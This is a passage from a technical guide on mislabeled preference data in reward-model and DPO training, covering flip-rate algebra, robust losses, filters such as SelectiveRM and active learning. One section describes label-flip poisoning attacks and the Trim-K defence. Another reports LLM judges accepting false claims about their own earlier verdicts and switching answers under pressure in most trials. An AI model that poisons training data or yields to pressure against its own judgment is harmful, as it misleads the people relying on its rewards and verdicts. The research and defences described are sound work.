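The first term counts the votes for A that remain A, and the second counts the votes for B that flip to A. With p = 0.90 and ε = 0.2, the observed share is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Liang and colleagues prove that the best DPO solution on flipped data reproduces this observed share rather than the true share. The same holds for a sufficiently flexible reward model, because it minimises the same loss.

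Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is log(p / (1 − p)), so the gap in this example falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

| True preference | Observed with 20% flips | True score gap | Implied score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Wrong labels move every probability towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order of the answers stays the same as long as ε is below one half. The score gaps shrink by different proportions, with the largest shrinking most. At ε = 0.2, no gap can exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so the reward model most understates the difference between a good answer and a terrible one. Doubling all the scores would not correct this, and more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

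Flips also reduce the information in each label. For a near-even pair, a flip rate of ε multiplies the effect of a small change in the true gap on the observed share by (1 − 2ε), while the random scatter of the votes stays the same. Information is proportional to the square of that effect, so it is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.2 this is 0.36, so the team needs 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many labels for the same precision. The multiple is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. It is larger for lopsided pairs. When the true preference is 0.90, a flip rate of 20% means the team needs about six times as many labels.

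*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) finds the same factor in a bound on the error of a trained policy. When the loss is corrected for a known flip rate ε, the bound is proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where √(d/n) is the same term as in the bound for linear scorers. Matching the bound for clean labels again requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. By this measure, 5,000 labels with a fifth flipped are worth about 1,800 clean ones.

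### When errors depend on the pair

Annotators rarely prefer gibberish to a clear answer, but they often choose wrongly when both answers are decent or the topic is unfamiliar. Researchers call this instance-dependent noise, meaning that each pair has its own probability of being mislabeled. Cleanlab's method instead assumes that the error rate depends only on the true class, which is another reason to distrust its estimates here.

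The flip formula still holds for each pair separately, but it no longer guarantees that the observed preference favors the better response. If annotators mislabel some type of pair more than half the time, the observed preference for that type is reversed, and a reward model trained on more such data becomes more confident in the wrong order. This can happen even when the flip rate over the whole dataset is only 10%.

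Wrong labels can follow a pattern, and answer length is a common example. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the probability that a label is flipped as a function of features of the pair, including answer length. Methods designed to tolerate wrong labels can backfire when the errors follow such a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), Cho, Kim and Kim trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF with DPO and several of its variants. In one test they flipped labels according to length, so that shorter answers tended to win. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr. DPO, a variant designed to tolerate wrong labels, ordered test pairs less accurately than plain DPO.

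### Choices that people and models fail to defend

Wu's first experiment tested how firmly annotators hold the preferences they report. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, workers saw their selected answer on a new page and were asked to justify it. On four trials per person, the selected answer was secretly replaced with the other one, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Workers noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

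One worker chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment's practical lesson is that asking annotators to confirm or explain a recorded choice is a weak check on whether the record is right. The 91% does not measure how often labels are flipped in practice, since ordinary annotation software does not swap answers. It also overstates how much people forget, because in 69 of the 200 swaps the worker raised no objection but gave a written reason that matched the answer they had originally chosen. The page showed only one answer, with no A or B label, whereas professional annotators often see both answers throughout.

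Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen LLM judges, using 200 pairs. After each judge chose an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine judges accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Some of the resistance depended on the judge having written out its reasons. When the first reply contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly for four judges, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

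Open pressure changed judges' choices far more often. When the message correctly named the judge's choice but called the other answer much better, the median judge switched in 91.4% of trials. This figure covers thirteen judges, because a coding error invalidated the results for two others. The judges included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so current models may behave differently. Neither manipulation arises when a judge reads each pair in a fresh conversation, but pipelines that show the judge an earlier verdict or hint at the expected answer are at risk.

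### Reward models trained on flipped labels

The third experiment measured how flipped labels affect a reward model. Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion) on them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Wu repeated each condition with several random seeds and tested every model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

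As the flip rate rose, accuracy hardly changed at first. The average margin halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The formula above predicts halving at 25% for near-even pairs.

| Labels flipped at random | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

These rates come on top of the errors already in HH-RLHF, so the true noise at each step was higher.

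In Wu's experiments, the choice of which pairs to mislabel mattered more than the number mislabeled. Flipping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, while flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both backbones. With DeBERTa, the small-margin flips made the model rank 40% of test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained without flips, compared with 23% for the large-margin flips.

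This is surprising, because the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts the weights most for pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin. Wu attributes the result to close pairs supplying a disproportionate share of what the model learns. The test was also harsher than ordinary annotation, because Wu flipped the label on every close pair in the selected group, whereas annotators who guess would get about half of them right. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of a consistent bias on close pairs than about the effect of annotators' uncertainty.

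The noisier reward models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the scores shrank towards zero but their ranking still followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. (Wu's headline comparison of 0.16 with 0.39 mixes two kinds of correlation, so it exaggerates the rise.)

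Finally, Wu used the reward models for best-of-N sampling. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained on unflipped labels (the clean model) then graded the selected answers. The clean model's selections scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer. This gain was smaller for models trained at higher flip rates and disappeared at 50%. The clean model graded its own selections, which probably inflates its lead, and its training labels included the errors already in HH-RLHF.

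As N grew, the highest score from every reward model rose, even for the model trained with 50% of its labels flipped. The maximum of 64 scores cannot be lower than the maximum of any 32 of them, so rising scores are not evidence that selection is working.

### Why accuracy can hide the damage

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so a pair the model orders correctly by 0.01 counts as much as one it orders correctly by 3. Randomly flipped labels mainly shrink margins, and shrinking alone never changes a sign. But the model's other errors can reverse a small margin more easily than a large one.

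Reversals can also cancel out in the accuracy score. Wu's DeBERTa models trained with 10% of labels flipped ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from those trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would occur between any two training runs, but accuracy shows only their net effect. Errors in the test labels make it a still less reliable measure.

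Calibration can be even more misleading. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the UltraFeedback labels, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was overconfident, and the flips pulled its probabilities towards 0.5. A scorer that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would have no calibration error on a balanced test, even though it could not tell which response was better.

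A team can detect the damage by comparing its reward model with one trained on labels known to be clean, though few teams have such a model. In Wu's tests, a standard statistical comparison of the two models' errors detected the damage 64% of the time at a flip rate of 10%, and every time at flip rates of 20% or more.

### Is random noise harmless?

Reward models can probably tolerate a fair number of wrong labels. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on both held-out pairs and RewardBench held up until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test on an 8B reward model trained on HelpSteer2's graded preferences. Replacing a quarter of the grades with random ones lowered the RewardBench score from 84.3% to 80.4% and left the score on RM-Bench, another benchmark, unchanged at about 65%. Moving every grade up or down by one step, which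 changes the strength of a preference but cannot reverse it, had almost no effect, giving 84.6% on RewardBench.

Some losses were larger than the averages show. When half the grades were replaced with random ones, which reverses about a fifth of the preferences, RewardBench's safety score fell by only 2 points but its reasoning score fell by 18. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.6% on the easy pairs but fell from 41.8% to 34.6% on the hard pairs, which set a plainly written good answer against a more elaborate bad one. That drop fits Wu's finding that noise increases reliance on surface features. The evidence is thin, because each figure comes from a single training run and the hard-pair score recovered to 40.5% when three quarters of the grades were random.

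Policies trained directly on the pairs appear to be more easily harmed by wrong labels. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Its length-corrected win rate against a reference model, as scored by a judge, was about 32% with the original labels and 25% with a fifth of them flipped at random. A better loss may prevent much of this damage. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives suspect pairs less weight and reports that performance did not decline as random flips rose from 10% to 30%. At each rate, judges preferred its policy to one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels.

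The objection is therefore mostly right about ranking accuracy when pairs are plentiful and the errors are random, but small teams usually have neither plentiful pairs nor random errors. The smallest dataset that Shen and colleagues used had about 30,000 pairs. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, it held as much information as 4,800 clean pairs after 30% of its labels were flipped. A team with 500 pairs and the same flip rate has the equivalent of 80 clean pairs.

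## Losses and filters that tolerate wrong labels

A team that cannot recheck its labels can instead train with a loss that reduces the harm from wrong labels, or look for suspect labels and flip, soften or drop them. These methods can recover only part of the performance lost to wrong labels, and the loss in ranking accuracy may be modest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that an ordinary reward model trained on HelpSteer2 fell from 84.3% to 75.7% on RewardBench when half its grades were random, so removing all the noise would have gained about nine points. Wrong labels damage margins more than rankings, and some of these methods repair margins while others make them worse.

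### Label smoothing and the corrected loss

The simplest methods assume that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. Let m be the reward of the recorded winner minus the reward of the recorded loser, and let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the ordinary loss. Reversing the label changes the loss to L(−m), which equals L(m) + m.

Label smoothing trains on both versions of each label, weighted by how likely each is to be right:

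smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × L(m) + ε × L(−m) = L(m) + ε × m.

The extra term in label smoothing penalises large margins. With ε = 0.1, the loss on a single pair is lowest at a margin of 2.2, so fitting a wrong label with a larger margin than that increases the loss. But random label flips already shrink the margins, and smoothing shrinks them further.

Chowdhury and colleagues change the sign to undo the shrinking. They developed their corrected loss for DPO and note that it also works for reward models:

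corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(m) − m × ε / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over label errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on a clean label. Suppose the reward model scores the truly better response m higher than the other. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the corrected loss is the one above. With probability ε the label is reversed, so L(m) and L(−m) swap places. In the average over both cases, the L(−m) terms have coefficients −ε(1 − ε) and +ε(1 − ε), which cancel. The L(m) coefficients add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L(m).

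The average is right, but the individual values can be extreme. At a margin of 2 and ε = 0.2, L(m) is 0.127 and L(−m) is 2.127, so a correctly labelled pair has a corrected loss of

(0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127) / 0.6 = −0.54.

The corrected loss is −0.54 for a correctly labelled pair and 2.79 for a wrongly labelled one. If one label in five is wrong, the corrected loss averages 0.127, which equals the uncorrected loss with the correct label, but its standard deviation is 1.33, about ten times the average.

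The negative value is a sign of a worse problem, which is that the corrected loss has no lower limit. Ordinary training stops pushing on a pair once the model fits its label, but the correction adds a constant push of ε / (1 − 2ε), or one third at ε = 0.2, towards the recorded label. The pushes from right and wrong labels would balance if each pair had many labels. With only one label per pair, a flexible model can lower the loss indefinitely by widening the margin on every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Even a linear head can do this when there are few pairs, so a small team that uses the corrected loss also needs a penalty on large weights or early stopping.

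### Guessing the flip rate wrongly

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known. The table shows what happens when ε is unknown, for pairs where 90% of careful annotators would choose answer A and 20% of the labels are flipped. The values follow from the formulas above if there are plenty of labels.

| Loss | Fitted probability that A is better | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.90 | 2.20 |
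| Ordinary loss | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.1 (too low) | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.2 (right) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.25 (too high) | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.3 (too high) | none | grows without limit |

Guessing too low a noise rate still repairs part of the damage from wrong labels, but guessing too high can be worse than making no correction. The more strongly annotators favor one response, the smaller the overestimate needed to cause harm. If 99% of careful annotators would choose A, a guess of 0.21 is enough to make the reward gap grow without limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2. Some estimates of real noise are higher, but starting near 0.05 is safer.

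Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation, which is difficult when the held-out labels are noisy too. The ordinary loss on noisy labels is lowest for a model that reproduces the noisy probabilities, so using it to choose ε favours ε = 0. Accuracy hardly depends on the size of the margins. A few dozen carefully checked pairs would probably work better for choosing ε.

There is also a gentler correction, which Chowdhury and colleagues consider before proposing their own. It puts the flips inside the predicted probability:

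loss = −log[(1 − ε) × σ(m) + ε × σ(−m)].

They object that its average differs from the clean loss, which is true, but with enough data and the right ε its minimum is still at the correct gap of 2.20. At ε = 0.2 the loss also stays between 0.22 and 1.61 for any margin, so no single pair can dominate training. This seems the better of the two corrections for a team that wants usable margins from few labels, although the evidence for it is more algebraic than experimental.

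### Symmetric losses

A third kind of loss needs no estimate of ε. A loss ℓ is symmetric if

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

for every margin m, where K is a constant. With a share ε of labels flipped, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) × ℓ(m) + ε × ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) × ℓ(m) + ε × K.

The noisy loss is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so a reward model that minimises the clean loss also minimises the noisy one for any flip rate below one half. The ordinary loss fails the condition because L(m) + L(−m) changes with the margin, from 1.39 at a margin of 0 to 2.25 at a margin of 2.

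The best-known symmetric loss is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = σ(−m), which is the probability the model assigns to the response the annotator rejected. It differs most from the ordinary loss on pairs that the model confidently ranks in the opposite order to the label. At a margin of −3, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.95 under the ordinary loss and 0.05 under the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss therefore gives little weight to wrong labels that contradict everything else the model has learned, but also to correct labels on pairs that the model badly misjudges.

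When some labels are wrong, a symmetric loss preserves the ranking of responses but not the size of their scores. For example, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the gap between the scores of A and B is infinite, whether 60% or 99% of annotators prefer A. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that a correct ranking is enough for RLHF to improve on the starting model. The paper does not show that a correct ranking yields the best policy, and it generally will not, because the optimal policy depends on e^(score/β). Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking within a prompt, so the distorted score sizes do not affect it.

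Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66.2% with the ordinary loss and 80.9% with the sigmoid loss. Over 100 epochs, a model trained with the ordinary loss has many chances to memorise wrong labels, so the gap would probably be smaller after the single epoch that is usual for language models.

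They then trained Llama 3.2 3B directly on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. They gave the corrected loss the true rate of the added label flips.

| Win rate (%) by share of labels flipped | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 60.2 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 54.4 |
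| DPO with corrected loss | 60.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss performed best at every flip rate, and its lead over DPO grew from 3.0 to 5.2 points. It also led throughout on HH-RLHF, by 1.3 to 2.6 points. The corrected loss never beat plain DPO by more than 0.1 points on either dataset. This conflicts with the results of Chowdhury and colleagues, who found the corrected loss more robust than DPO and smoothing on film-review sentiment and on HH-RLHF.

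One possible reason is that margins stay small in a short run. Near a margin of zero, the correction multiplies each pair's gradient by 1 / (1 − 2ε), and smoothing multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel uniform scaling, so training with any of the three losses would then produce nearly the same model.

### Voting by several reward models

The losses above treat all labels as equally suspect, whereas filters try to identify the wrong ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. They averaged the ten margins for each pair and called the result its preference strength. A negative strength means that the models, on average, score the response labelled as worse higher than the other, even though they were trained on that label.

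In one HH-RLHF pair, someone asked how to study efficiently for a test. The recorded winner was "That's a tough one", and the loser was a paragraph of sensible advice. The pair's strength was −5.86, and about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a negative strength.

To check whether strength tracks label quality, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, sorted the pairs by strength and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of pairs in the lowest group, 54% in the group nearest zero and 96% in the highest. If GPT-4 was right, flipping every label in the lowest group would correct 84% of them and make 16% wrong, while flipping every label in the group nearest zero would correct 46% and make 54% wrong.

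The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two had accuracy near 50%. Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth made those pairs about as useful as normal data. These results are weaker evidence of wrong labels than they seem, because the researchers selected those pairs for contradicting the pattern in the other pairs. A model trained on them alone was bound to do badly on a test drawn from the same source, whether or not the labels were wrong.

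Wang and colleagues tried flipping the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest strengths. They also tried replacing every label with a soft label, σ(strength), which is the target probability that the recorded winner is better. This probability is 0.88 for a pair with a strength of 2, 0.5 for a pair at zero, and 0.003 for the study-advice pair. Soft labels avoid a sharp cutoff, but the new model learns to match the old models' average, including any mistakes they share.

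With Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, the ordinary model's validation accuracy peaked at about 4,500 steps and then fell, while the accuracy of models trained with flipped or soft labels stayed stable. The ordinary model peaked higher on the original validation labels but not on labels that GPT-4 had cleaned, so part of its peak accuracy came from fitting noise.

Wang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 Turbo compare them on 100 prompts per test. On harmful prompts, the policy trained with soft labels beat the ordinary one 69 times and lost 7 times. On requests for help, it won 24 times and lost 16 times, a difference that could be due to chance. It also scored 6.32 against 5.82 on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended questions. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, its answers were 14% longer, and judges often favour longer answers.

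The method's main drawback, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it needs ten 7B models. A small team can get a similar signal from linear heads on a frozen backbone, trained by cross-validation as for Cleanlab, so that no head scores a label it was trained on and may have memorised.

### When dropping suspect pairs pays

A hard pair with a correct label can have the same low strength as an easy pair with a wrong one. Filtering out low-strength pairs therefore also removes close pairs, which provided much of the signal in Wu's experiments.

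A rough test for when to drop pairs follows from the rule that n pairs with flip rate ε hold as much information as n(1 − 2ε)² clean pairs. Dropping a small group of pairs increases the total information only if the fraction of wrong labels in the group exceeds 0.25 + ε/2. If 20% of all labels are wrong, more than 35% of the group's labels must be wrong. Flipping the group's labels instead helps only if more than 50% of them are wrong. The rule treats all pairs as equally informative, so the threshold should be higher for pairs whose responses are close in quality.

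Geometric anchoring, a method from Cho and colleagues, looks for pairs whose margins are fragile. For each batch, the method finds the small change to the model's weights that lowers the average margin fastest, and measures how far each pair's margin falls under that change. It then restores the original weights and makes a normal update in which the pairs with the largest falls count for less.

Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random and tracked these weights. By the end of the first epoch, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. Flipped pairs did tend to get lower weights, but about 70% of the lowest-weighted fifth were clean. Dropping that fifth from a set of 10,000 pairs would leave 8,000 and lower the flip rate only from 20% to 17.5%. By the rule above, the data would go from the equivalent of 3,600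 clean pairs to about 3,400.

Geometric anchoring avoids this loss by giving suspect pairs less weight instead of removing them. In the Mistral 7B test with 20% random flips, SimPO's win rate fell to 25.1%, while geometric anchoring reached 27.8% and Dr. DPO reached 27.4%. Geometric anchoring makes each training step take about twice as long. Cho and colleagues tested it only for training policies directly.

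### SelectiveRM: leaving out labels that do not fit

SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, builds the filter into the loss. It assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores, so a wrong label stands out from the labels on similar answers. It works on labels for single answers, such as good or bad, and would need adapting for comparisons.

Ordinary training compares each answer's label with the model's prediction for that same answer. SelectiveRM can match the label with the prediction for a different but similar answer. For label i and prediction j, the cost of a match is

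cost = (squared distance between the embeddings of answers i and j) + (loss of prediction j against label i).

The embeddings come from a frozen backbone. Optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another, finds the set of matches with the lowest total cost. In its standard form, it must fully match every label and every prediction, although it can split a label among several predictions.

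This requirement forces the model to fit wrong labels. Suppose a batch contains five almost identical good answers, the model gives each a 0.9 probability of being good, and one is mislabeled "bad". Each correct label adds 0.105 to the loss, while the wrong one adds 2.30, or 85% of the total. Training can substantially reduce the wrong label's share of the loss only by lowering the score of a good answer.

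SelectiveRM therefore matches only a fraction κ of the data. With κ = 0.8 in this example, the solver can leave out one label in five, and it leaves out the wrong one because that gives the smallest total mismatch. The model then updates only on the remaining matches. The program repeats the matching at every step, so a label left out early can return if the predictions change.

Pan and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on frozen embeddings from an existing 8B reward model. They flipped 20% of the training labels and measured mean squared error on clean labels.

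| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Loss correction with estimated flip rates | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Best earlier method (ILDE) | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The error was 11% to 36% lower than with ordinary training, but only slightly lower than with ILDE, which softens labels. Most of the gain came from leaving labels out. A version that used partial matching but ignored the embeddings achieved at least 84% of the improvement on each dataset.

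Pan and colleagues also trained policies for 20 steps against these reward models and tested them with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With Qwen2.5 7B, the share of answers that DeepSeek-V3 judged safe rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench and from 21.7% to 26.8% on FFT.

Training on frozen embeddings takes little compute, but the matching adds work because the solver compares every label in a batch with every prediction. Results improved up to a batch size of 512, which requires about 262,000 comparisons per step. Batches of that size are easy for a small network on stored embeddings but much harder when fine-tuning a whole backbone.

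Choosing κ is a bigger difficulty. Performance peaked when κ was close to the true share of clean labels, which the researchers knew because they had flipped the labels themselves. For real data, they estimate that share with Cleanlab. Its noise estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP are doubtful, and they would set κ at 0.61 and 0.52, so SelectiveRM would ignore up to half the data. A team without a better estimate should probably start at 0.8 or 0.9 and compare a few values on checked labels.

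### Defences against deliberate flips

To defend against attackers who choose which labels to flip, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* measures before training how much damage each flip could do. In a linear model, flipping a label changes the pair's gradient by an amount proportional to the distance between the two answers' feature vectors. This distance does not depend on the label, so the attacker cannot disguise it. The same algebra applies to a linear reward head.

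The defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the greatest distance, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The researchers flipped the 30% of SHP labels with the greatest potential impact and measured how far the trained policy diverged from one trained on clean labels. Trimming cut the KL divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the soft version cut it to 0.064. Against an attack aimed at a specific target policy, trimming with a penalty on large weight changes reduced the divergence by only 9% compared with the penalty alone.

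Underestimating K loses the guarantee, and overestimating it throws away clean data. Trimming is also poorly suited to ordinary labeling mistakes, because it removes the pairs whose answers differ most, which annotators usually label correctly.

### When the error rate varies from pair to pair

Real annotators err mostly on close pairs, which harms the corrected loss with a single ε more than the other methods. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong on average, but that annotators make no mistakes on an easy pair, where 90% of them prefer the same response. A correction with ε = 0.2 assumes that flips have already reduced this agreement to 90%. Flips at that rate would leave at most 80% agreement, so the margin grows without limit.

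Symmetric losses work better when flip rates vary between pairs. If a pair has flip rate e, its average loss is (1 − 2e) times its loss under the correct label, plus a constant. A noisy pair therefore gets less weight, but its average gradient still points in the right direction as long as e is below one half. Nishimori and colleagues prove their guarantees only for flip rates that do not depend on the pair. A small model may also still get noisy pairs wrong in order to fit clean ones.

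Even the ordinary loss can handle errors of this kind if there is enough data. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so errors were most common on close pairs but never outnumbered correct labels on any pair. Although 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, reward still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The researchers suspect more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

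Label errors are much harder to handle when they outnumber correct labels on some type of pair. If annotators usually choose the longer answer when it is worse, a model trained with a symmetric loss learns the wrong ranking with full confidence. Ten reward models trained on those labels will agree with one another, and SelectiveRM will discard the few correct labels as outliers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern. They designed it for errors that vary from answer to answer, but the label flips they describe in their tests occur at fixed rates.

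Cho and colleagues did test a systematic error, the length-based flips that made Dr. DPO less accurate than plain DPO. With 20% of labels flipped this way, geometric anchoring ordered 58.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 54.3% for DPO. With 40% flipped, both methods scored 52.0%. DPO did worse with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%, so small differences in this test mean little.

Noisy labels alone are not enough to estimate a separate error rate for each pair, because different combinations of true preference and error rate can produce the same data. If 74% of labels on some type of pair favour A, the true share may be 74% with no errors, 80% with a tenth of labels flipped, or 90% with a fifth flipped.

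*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few clean labels to choose between such explanations. A small network predicts two error rates for each answer, one for good answers marked bad and one for the reverse. The method uses these rates to estimate the true label from the recorded one. It adjusts the network, using optimal transport, until the answers and their estimated labels resemble the clean set, then trains the reward model with a loss corrected by each answer's rates. The paper reports better results than earlier methods for noisy labels. Its proof that the corrected loss matches the clean loss on average assumes that the estimated rates are right, so the clean labels must cover the kinds of answers that annotators mislabel.

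### What to try first on a small budget

The baseline that takes the least compute is a single pass over the data with the ordinary loss and a penalty on large weights. Switching to the sigmoid loss takes one line of code and doesn't require an estimate of the noise. It is best suited to best-of-N sampling, where only the ranking matters. If reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, light smoothing with ε around 0.05 to 0.1 is a safer start than the corrected loss, although it shrinks the margins and has shown no clear benefit in the policy tests above. A team with a good estimate of ε can try the version of the loss that puts the label flips inside the probability.

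Cross-validated linear heads are the next step, and are best used to decide which labels a person should reread. With 500 pairs, rereading the 50 most suspect takes little time. The team also learns what share of the flagged labels are wrong, which it needs to know before dropping or flipping others automatically. SelectiveRM is worth trying when the data are ratings of single answers and the embeddings are already stored. Geometric anchoring suits a team that trains a policy directly and can accept twice the training time.

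## Choosing which comparisons to label and what to ask of annotators

Noise-tolerant losses and filters make better use of labels a team already has. A team still buying labels can also choose which pairs to show annotators and what to ask about them. Most teams pick pairs at random and ask only which answer is better. Both practices waste some money, but for reward models the actual savings from the alternatives are smaller than the headline figures.

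### The active-learning loop

Active learning means using the current model to choose which examples to label next. With comparisons, the loop has five steps:

1. Annotators label a small random set of pairs, and the team trains a first reward model on them.
2. One or more language models write several answers to each of many new prompts, which gives a pool of unlabelled pairs.
3. A program estimates how useful a label on each pair would be.
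4. Annotators label the most useful pairs, up to a fixed batch size.
5. The team retrains the reward model on all the labels so far and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) ran this loop in *Reviving The Classics* with 500 new prompts per round. Each prompt had ten answers, which form 45 pairs, so each round had 22,500 possible comparisons. The program drew 20,000 at random and selected between 125 and 1,000 of those for labelling. The reward model was a small network on stored embeddings, and retraining it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes. Retraining a whole backbone every round would take far more compute, so the loop is best suited to frozen backbones.

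### How much one label can reveal

For a linear reward head with weights w, the predicted probability that answer A wins is p = σ(w · z), where z is the difference between the two answers' features. Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the weights is (y − p) × z. The slope averages zero, and y has variance p(1 − p), so the average of the slope multiplied by its own transpose is

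information = p(1 − p) × z zᵀ.

The outer product z zᵀ is a square matrix containing the product of every pair of entries of z. The whole expression is called the Fisher information. It adds up across comparisons, and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights.

The factor p(1 − p) is the curvature from the error bound for linear scorers. It favours evenly matched pairs, falling from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to 0.09 when p is 0.9. The outer product tends to favour uneven pairs, because it is larger when the answers differ more, and such answers often have a wider score gap.

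The best compromise is easy to find when the answers differ in only one feature. If that feature's true weight is 1, the feature difference equals the score gap g, and the information is g² × p(1 − p).

| Score gap | Probability that the better answer wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.09 |

The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where annotators pick the better answer more than 90% of the time. The most informative pair is therefore much less evenly matched than the factor p(1 − p) alone would suggest.

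### D-optimal selection

With several features, the total information is a matrix, which must be reduced to a single number to compare sets of pairs. D-optimal selection uses the determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights, because the region's volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant.

Suppose a reward model has two features and the team can label two pairs. If both pairs have a predicted probability of 0.5 and differ by one unit only in feature one, each adds 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of the matrix and nothing elsewhere, so the determinant is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If the team replaces one of them with a pair that has a predicted probability of 0.9 and differs by one unit only in feature two, the diagonal entries become 0.25 and 0.09, and the determinant rises to 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225.

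The entropy rule, which picks the pairs with probabilities closest to 0.5, would choose the two even pairs, and the team would learn nothing about the weight of feature two. Uncertain pairs can all be uncertain for the same reason, in which case labelling many of them gives redundant information. They also tend to be close pairs, where annotators make most of their mistakes.

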